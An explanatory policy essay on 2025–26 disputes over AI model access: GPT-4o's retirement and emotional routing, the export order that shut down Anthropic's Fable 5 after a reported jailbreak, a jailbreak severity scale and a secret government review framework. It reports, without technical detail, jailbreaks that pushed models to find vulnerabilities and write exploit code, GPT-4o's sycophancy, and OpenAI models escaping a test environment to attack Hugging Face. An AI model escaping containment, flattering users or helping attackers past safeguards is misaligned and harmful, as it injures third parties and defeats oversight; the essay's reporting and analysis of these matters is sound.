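GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

They didn't get it back completely. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat about a sensitive or emotional topic. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth might get a different model when she most wanted that warmth. OpenAI was more open about this than Anthropic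 was about its hidden limit, but users can't tell from a general announcement which of their messages another model answered.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had more personality and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it. If OpenAI counted free users, most of the users it counted couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people.

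OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers, but this was an imperfect substitute for the version in ChatGPT. Wu found that on 17 February the company removed the matching developer version, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users tried to recreate the model themselves.

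### Who protested, and why

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and around 6% did both. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concluded that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, though the data can only show that the two occurred together.

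Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with the help of a language model. The users' dispute had grown well beyond access to GPT-4o to include whether its replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions about the model were reasonable.

Neither study can show what most users thought, because people who post under a protest hashtag care the most, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Still, some of the posts came from people who had built their work around the model and suddenly had to rebuild it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares the psychological safety of several GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost ability. That may fit many of the posts, but it doesn't fit the ones from people who had to rebuild their work.

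Attachment is also hard to interpret as evidence of benefit. A user who says GPT-4o was her safe haven may be describing a real benefit, but someone unhealthily dependent on it would protest just as loudly. One researcher warned that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its removal. Researchers can't tell benefit from dependence by counting protesters. They would need to follow users' health, sleep and friendships before and after the change.

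### The evidence of harm

OpenAI had reasons to worry about GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew an update because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). A sycophantic model can encourage a bad decision or a delusion that a friend would object to. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Other plaintiffs brought similar cases in November. These allegations are unproven, but a company that receives them can't responsibly wait for a verdict before it acts. OpenAI announced the new routing a week after the Raine family sued.

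The timing suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to protect itself as well as its users. These goals mostly aligned, since fewer harmed users would mean fewer lawsuits. They could conflict if OpenAI switched models for too many messages. A user who is grieving but in no danger gains nothing from losing the model she chose. OpenAI still has a reason to switch her, because it has more to fear from missing one crisis than from irritating a thousand subscribers.

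The evidence supports intervening in dangerous conversations much more strongly than it supports the first removal of GPT-4o, in August. Routing targets the riskiest moments, whereas the removal also affected people who used the model for fiction or marketing. OpenAI could have reduced the risk without surprising these users if it had given notice and kept the old model available for a transition, as it did once users complained. The final retirement came with 15 days' notice, which is enough time to save old conversations but short for a business that has to test and adjust to a replacement.

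### Four questions for users

A user can't inspect a provider's motives, but she can ask whether the provider disclosed a change, whether anyone can check the reason for it, whether the provider gains from it, and whether she has an alternative. The answers differ a good deal between these cases:

| Change | Disclosed? | Can outsiders check the reason? | Does the provider gain? | Is there an alternative? |
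|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden limit | In the system card, but not when it triggered | Very little | Yes, it slows rivals | Yes, but users wouldn't know they needed it |
| Fable 5's visible limit | Every time | Very little | Yes, it slows rivals | Opus, or another company's model |
| 30-day data retention | Yes, at launch | Partly; the attacks are well known | Little, if it keeps its promise not to train on the data | Older models, and later systems for businesses |
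| GPT-4o's emotional routing | In general terms | Partly | Yes, less legal risk | Another company's model |
| GPT-4o's retirement | 15 days ahead | Partly; OpenAI alone has the usage figures | Yes, fewer models to maintain | Newer models, or an older GPT-4o for developers |

Disclosure matters most, because users who don't know about a change can't question the reason for it or look for a substitute. A change isn't necessarily bad because the provider gains from it. Banks profit from stopping fraud, and their customers are glad they do. But when the provider gains and nobody else can check the reason for the change, users should want a real alternative before they depend on the model.

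Reading answers carefully doesn't replace disclosure, as experiments with advertising show. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot work personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly, but found them manipulative once they learned about them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to favour the advertiser, and a provider could do the same just as easily. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but users can't confirm this from their own conversations.

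Full disclosure is impossible, though. The LessWrong review points out that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answer through training, often in ways users can't see and the company doesn't fully understand. Detailed notices can also help attackers, as Anthropic feared. A more practical rule would require a provider to tell users whenever it replaces the model they chose, or weakens it because of who they are or what they asked. Anthropic adopted roughly this rule for Fable 5 within two days of the launch, accepting more false positives as a result.

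## The order of 12 June 2026 that switched off Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 came back 19 days later, after Anthropic added a filter and promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

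### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested the model, found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic.

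*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the finding reached the cabinet. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

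Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't explain. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could get the same results from other models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived soon after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

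Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for this risk. Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

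Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed off. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

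Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan reported that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

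### How an export can happen inside the United States

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a company in Seattle shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to her home country, known as a deemed export, even though nothing has crossed a border. The rule exists because she could go home and rebuild what she saw. Under the June order, letting a foreign national use Fable 5 counted as an export whether she was in Lyon or Seattle, even if she worked for Anthropic.

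Lutnick didn't need a new regulation because the Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed letter", which tells it that particular exports require a licence. He relied on two powers. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department had apparently never used it before. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

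It is doubtful that these powers extend to a hosted model, because people who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but not the model itself. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power today. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule against every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

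The government has a reasonable argument based on the law's purpose, if not its wording, because a foreign spy who can have a model write exploits hardly needs a copy of the model. But a ban based on nationality was a strange response to a jailbreak, which works for anyone who knows it, and Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. The ban makes more sense as a way to force the complete shutdown that officials had requested and failed to get.

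### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

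Anthropic had an interest in this result, and few outsiders could repeat the comparison because Amazon's report was private. The company showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and that turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. She regarded what Fable 5 had done as ordinary defensive work, and she thought removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing code.

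Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but they don't show how much more a determined person could have extracted in the same way. Officials cared about what the model could do without its filters. One told Axios that the administration did not consider rival models a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a more worrying result from Fable 5's system card. Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

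That is a better reason for concern than anything known from Amazon's report. But Anthropic had published it at launch, and the government did not act on it then. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, pointed out that Amazon was not claiming that anyone could give Fable 5 the core of an operating system and have it find all the bugs. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had evidence from the other companies that called, but on the public evidence, the jailbreak was too minor to justify withdrawing the model.

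### Whether defenders lost more than attackers

On 14 June, Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported over 40 signatures that evening. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported roughly 100 by 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. The signatures reflect how alarmed the profession was, but they add little to the technical evidence, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

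The signatories argued that the order took the best models from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They also argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do what had alarmed the government. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a substitute good enough for attackers should also be good enough for defenders. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements "contradict each other".

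Considering the two models separately resolves most of the contradiction. Fable 5's filters already sent much security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so defenders lost a better model for general programming but not much help with security. Mythos 5 had few such filters. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and attackers had no legitimate access. Taking away Mythos 5 therefore hurt almost only defenders. The signatories were right about Mythos 5, but their case was much less convincing for Fable 5.

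Even for Mythos 5, the damage over two weeks was probably small. Open-source maintainers already had far more reported flaws than they could patch, so a short pause in finding new ones would have delayed few repairs. Companies that used the model to check their own code before a release lost more. Attackers hardly needed either model. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. Nobody has published a count of attacks that the shutdown prevented or made possible, so any comparison of its effects on attackers and defenders depends on which of them had substitutes.

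Stamos and Moussouris were more worried about the precedent. If a government can withdraw a model because it helps find bugs, developers have a reason to remove that ability, which defenders use every day.

### The filter that brought Fable 5 back

As a remedy, Anthropic added a classifier in June that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked ordinary coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own comparison, had found the same vulnerabilities. An attacker might therefore have received equivalent help from Opus, unless it refused.

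The new filter can't have prevented much harm, then, at least from the behaviour Amazon had reported. The harm to defenders was more certain. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations in greatest need would never qualify for Mythos. Still, the choice in June was between Fable 5 with the filter and no Fable 5, and most users were better off with the filter. By September, Anthropic was letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so it seems to have given up much of the restriction within about two months.

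Fable 5's safeguards as a whole compared well with those of its rivals. In July, the research group FAR.AI tested four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### Who depended on the models

Few people could have come to depend on a model that had been out for three days, and its users could go back to Opus 4.8. The same order a year after launch would have done far more damage. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers' plans covered it only until 7 July, for up to half of their weekly limits. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

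Anthropic couldn't check nationality, which spared foreigners living in the United States from being singled out. With reliable checks, the company could have kept serving Americans, and an engineer on a work visa would have lost the model while American colleagues kept it. An order that cut off only foreigners would also be easier to issue, because it would cost the provider less and anger fewer voters. The identity documents that providers now collect for trusted access make a selective cut-off more practical.

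Companies had to work out where they were using the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a sales platform or coding tool might call Fable 5 without its users knowing, especially if it automatically adopted the newest model. The firm told clients to trace those connections, reroute or disable them, and record what they had done. It also told them to check their contracts and data rules before switching models, since a customer may have agreed to one model and not another. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government, had employees in Canada, so it would have had a problem even if Anthropic had kept the model on for Americans.

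Foreign organisations waited longest for Mythos 5. The approval of 26 June covered US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners. The order treated allies no better than rivals. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed its own AI. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in regulating AI, but what had just happened to his company showed the risk of relying on a single country. In August, supporters of open-weight models published an open letter warning that a few closed models create single points of failure, a worry that Willison connected with what had happened to Fable 5.

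### Whether politics drove the order

The government and Anthropic were already fighting over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label no US business had received before. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic the previous October of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation.

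Some of what officials said in June sounds personal. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) takes its title from one official's remark and reports that the administration regarded a security expert enlisted by Anthropic as a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, noted that the administration had repeatedly weakened other export controls. He asked in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind this one.

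Other evidence suggests that the government's fear was genuine. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company suffered. Security officials had also been uneasy for weeks. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it cut that company off quickly when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This makes sudden revenge a less likely motive, but it also suggests that officials treated Amazon's jailbreak partly as an occasion to do something they already wanted to do.

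The government's treatment of OpenAI also counts against a purely political motive. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, yet on 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request. However, the administration made that request before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after launch.

A White House official said that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. That is hard to fully believe, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic had less reason to accept its assurance that the jailbreak was minor. One source told Axios that Anthropic first denied there was a real issue, but a source close to the company disputed this. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei later took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction. The security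 concern was probably real, and bad relations probably made the response much harsher. Customers had reason to worry, since their access depended partly on how well a few executives and officials got on.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Neither side had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. Anthropic called it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the results:

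- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak scores 0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the total is the minimum score. Assessors may not lower it, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

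Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's jailbreak would also score 0, or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That is a sensible result, but Anthropic helped write the scoring rules just after it lost its product over this jailbreak.

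Measuring each jailbreak against the other models on sale can also hide a rise in the danger from all of them. If every developer's model becomes equally dangerous, each developer can truthfully say that its own jailbreaks add nothing, even though attackers as a group can do far more than before. Someone therefore also has to track how dangerous the models on sale are overall.

CNAS proposed giving that job to the government. Hayum wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from several companies and choose a proportionate response, from a patch to a complete cut-off. His four criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but he added whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that an agent carries out alone. This matters for hacking because an attack may take dozens of steps.

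Anthropic also opened a reporting channel for security researchers, though it doesn't pay for reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised the channel for letting anyone report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected companies. It criticised the channel for covering only computer security, and noted that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

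The idea of a common scale has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does. A shared score would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department something more precise to argue about on 12 June, but a commerce secretary could still send another letter without consulting an industry scale.

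## Government approval of customers and a confidential review process

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. By the end of June, officials were also influencing which customers got new models first. In August they finished rules for the reviews but showed them only to selected companies.

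### What the order asks of companies

An executive order directs government agencies but can't by itself place new duties on companies. The order of 2 June, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered after the test was developed. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and then work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access.

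The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may then have exclusive access to the model, so a developer that used all 30 days could keep the public waiting for much longer than a month. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

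The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls.

A separate clause gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software repairs with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who could choose whether to join. The clearinghouse would stop groups from scanning the same software, check the flaws they found, and help prioritise and distribute patches. Project Glasswing had needed this kind of help because repairs lagged far behind discoveries. The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models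 where appropriate. Few such organisations had got into Glasswing.

### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the administration asked the company to start instead with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had publicly named. In Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI said that it proposed names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, a day after the administration reportedly approved the release.

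The delay had some use, because outside testers spent part of it looking for ways around the safeguards. But OpenAI restricted all three sizes of GPT-5.6, not just the most dangerous one. The middle size, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which the public already had, at half the price. Holding Terra back made the public wait two weeks for the lower price, and it probably denied attackers very little, although OpenAI did report that all three sizes got better at hacking when they had more time to reason.

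OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the order against Anthropic had served as an implicit threat to every other developer. That threat can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By 26 June, however, OpenAI knew that refusing might bring a similar order.

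Objections came from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, recalled Trump's promise to win the AI race by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the supposedly voluntary programme had become a compulsory approval system.

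### Who picks the early customers

Until that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had vetted their own customers. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was taking over the vetting. Accounts of the report differ on whether this had already taken effect. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that new partners in Glasswing and in OpenAI's Daybreak scheme already needed government approval. Quartz (2026) described a plan for a clearinghouse programme called Gold Eagle to create a central body with authority to choose who got new models. The White House denied that it was approving releases and said participation was voluntary.

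The order does not give the clearinghouse authority over who may use a model. A separate part of the order only lets developers "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners. If Gold Eagle works as CNBC's sources said, officials have turned a body for coordinating patches into one that controls which customers get access.

Other evidence shows that officials had considerable influence, whatever its legal form. The Commerce Department approved the list of organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June, and by August Anthropic was choosing new Glasswing members together with the government. This does not show that officials can veto any customer, but a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release is unlikely to insist on a customer that officials oppose.

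### The framework that few people have seen

On 4 August the White House showed the finished or nearly finished framework to staff from selected companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. What the public knows comes mostly from people who were briefed and spoke anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these details:

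- **Models covered:** closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework clearly defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk".
- **Security during the review:** storage in a high-security environment, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model.
- **Reviewers:** officials from several parts of the administration instead of a single office.
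- **Timing:** companies should submit models that are close to their final form.

The framework exempts models with open weights and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, heard the same from three people and noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. The exemption is reasonable while that gap lasts, but it would be harder to defend if an open model reached the level that triggers a review, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

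Open-source developers thus escaped the review, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials generally left them and smaller companies out of the talks where the White House explained it. Meta, which has published the weights of some models, was an exception. An exempt company still has reason to care about the rules, because it may want to sell a closed model later or become a trusted partner, and officials could narrow an exemption that it has never read.

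On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Its signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left. The organisations accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them shape regulation in their favour. Earlier that month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

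The document was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the document covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears to have stayed secret into December. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The order doesn't require anyone to tell the public whether the government reviewed these models before release.

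### Why officials might look first

A company that sells a model earns money from an early release, while other people suffer most of the harm if criminals use it to attack a hospital. The company also lacks governments' intelligence about likely attackers. Many critics of the secrecy accept this argument. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that a security review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades. In a May letter advising the White House on how to run such reviews, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had recommended selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model.

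A short delay before release is also much less disruptive than a withdrawal afterwards. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 by 26 June, and its future users still had GPT-5.5. Fable 5's customers lost a model they had begun to use. Anthropic's early notice of the launch did not prevent this. A proper review in May might have, but only if officials had tested the model and settled their objections in time.

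The review does more harm if it delays every release, and defenders lose more by waiting if attackers already have a substitute. A few testers working for 30 days can also miss problems, as every developer's own testing has.

### What approved customers gain

Exempting chosen customers from a delay gives them a lead over their competitors, on top of the time everyone else loses. The size of the lead depends on how often developers replace their models. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest public model for 69 days before Fable 5.2 came out. Suppose a developer releases a better model every 69 days and approved customers get each one 13 days early, as they did with GPT-5.6. They would be a version ahead of their rivals for 13/69 of the time, or about 19%. If they got it 30 days early, the share would be about 43%.

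The uses a customer is allowed matter as much. Glasswing allowed only security work, so a bank's early access mostly protected the bank and its depositors. OpenAI announced no such limit for the GPT-5.6 preview. Officials had restricted that model because of its hacking ability, but it was also better at programming and biology. A software company on the list could presumably have used it to build products faster than a competitor that wasn't. Limiting early recipients to defensive work would remove most of this advantage with little loss of security.

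The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use the approval process for political favours. In its examples, officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the Center offers no evidence that anything like them has happened. But while the list and the criteria are secret, even an honest administration cannot prove that it is acting fairly.

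Secrecy also helps large firms because, as Stan points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), they are the ones that have read the rules. They can plan a launch around a review and ask an official what a vague phrase means. A smaller company approaching the frontier might not learn that the rules cover its model until after it has promised customers a release date. However, the reviews fall mainly on the largest developers, because companies with weaker models will probably never have to submit them. Large firms therefore gain the most over the few firms close to catching up, which are also the most likely to bring prices down.

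Uncertainty also affects customers. In a letter to the administration on 3 August, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that companies and allied governments would avoid relying on American models if they might lose them without notice, and that some would turn to Chinese ones. They cited a July test in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's network. The victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' refusals hindered the work. Although this was a failure of safeguards rather than of government approval, it shows how quickly a defender will switch when an American model is unavailable.

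### Risks before release

The July break-in also exposed a gap in any rule that applies only once a model is released. OpenAI was evaluating the models internally when they escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, so a ban on selling them to the public would not have prevented the attack. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

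Companies have strong reasons to use their best models internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, mention automating research, speeding up important business processes and handling sensitive data. They examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found that some were so ambiguous in scope that they might not cover internal systems. The White House framework's storage rules and access logs may help during the review, but a developer can use a model for months before offering it to the government.

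Confidentiality also keeps the public from seeing what government agencies do. The National Security Agency, which decides which models the order covers, conducts electronic espionage, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful for that work. The order mentions "use" requirements for models that companies share but doesn't specify them. A review meant to keep hacking tools from attackers could therefore give the agency a tool for attacking foreign networks. Some people will consider that a benefit, but they can't judge it without knowing whether the agency may keep the flaws it finds secret or must report them so they can be fixed.

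### Four standards for a fair process

De Mooy proposes judging the framework by the kind of procedure that companies get in other regulated fields. Four of the standards at issue are published criteria, time limits, reasons for decisions and review by a court or other independent body. The process of 2026 compares with them as follows:

| Standard | What the order or framework provides | What is missing |
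|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A classified test and a confidential definition | Any public threshold for models or criteria for partners |
| Time limits | Up to 30 days for the government's access | A start date, a limit on the partner stage and a rule for when time runs out |
| Reasons given | No duty to explain a decision | Written reasons for developers and rejected customers |
| Independent review | No appeal in the order | A quick appeal and a clear route to court |

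The government can publish its criteria without revealing how it tests models. De Mooy notes that for decades, export rules stated which encryption key lengths they covered while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could say that it reviews any model able to take over a company network on its own, and keep the test network secret. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would make it easier to predict which models need review. Some laws and bills use 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but more efficient methods and later training can make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold. The criteria for trusted partners could be fully public, because knowing that water companies qualify doesn't help anyone attack them.

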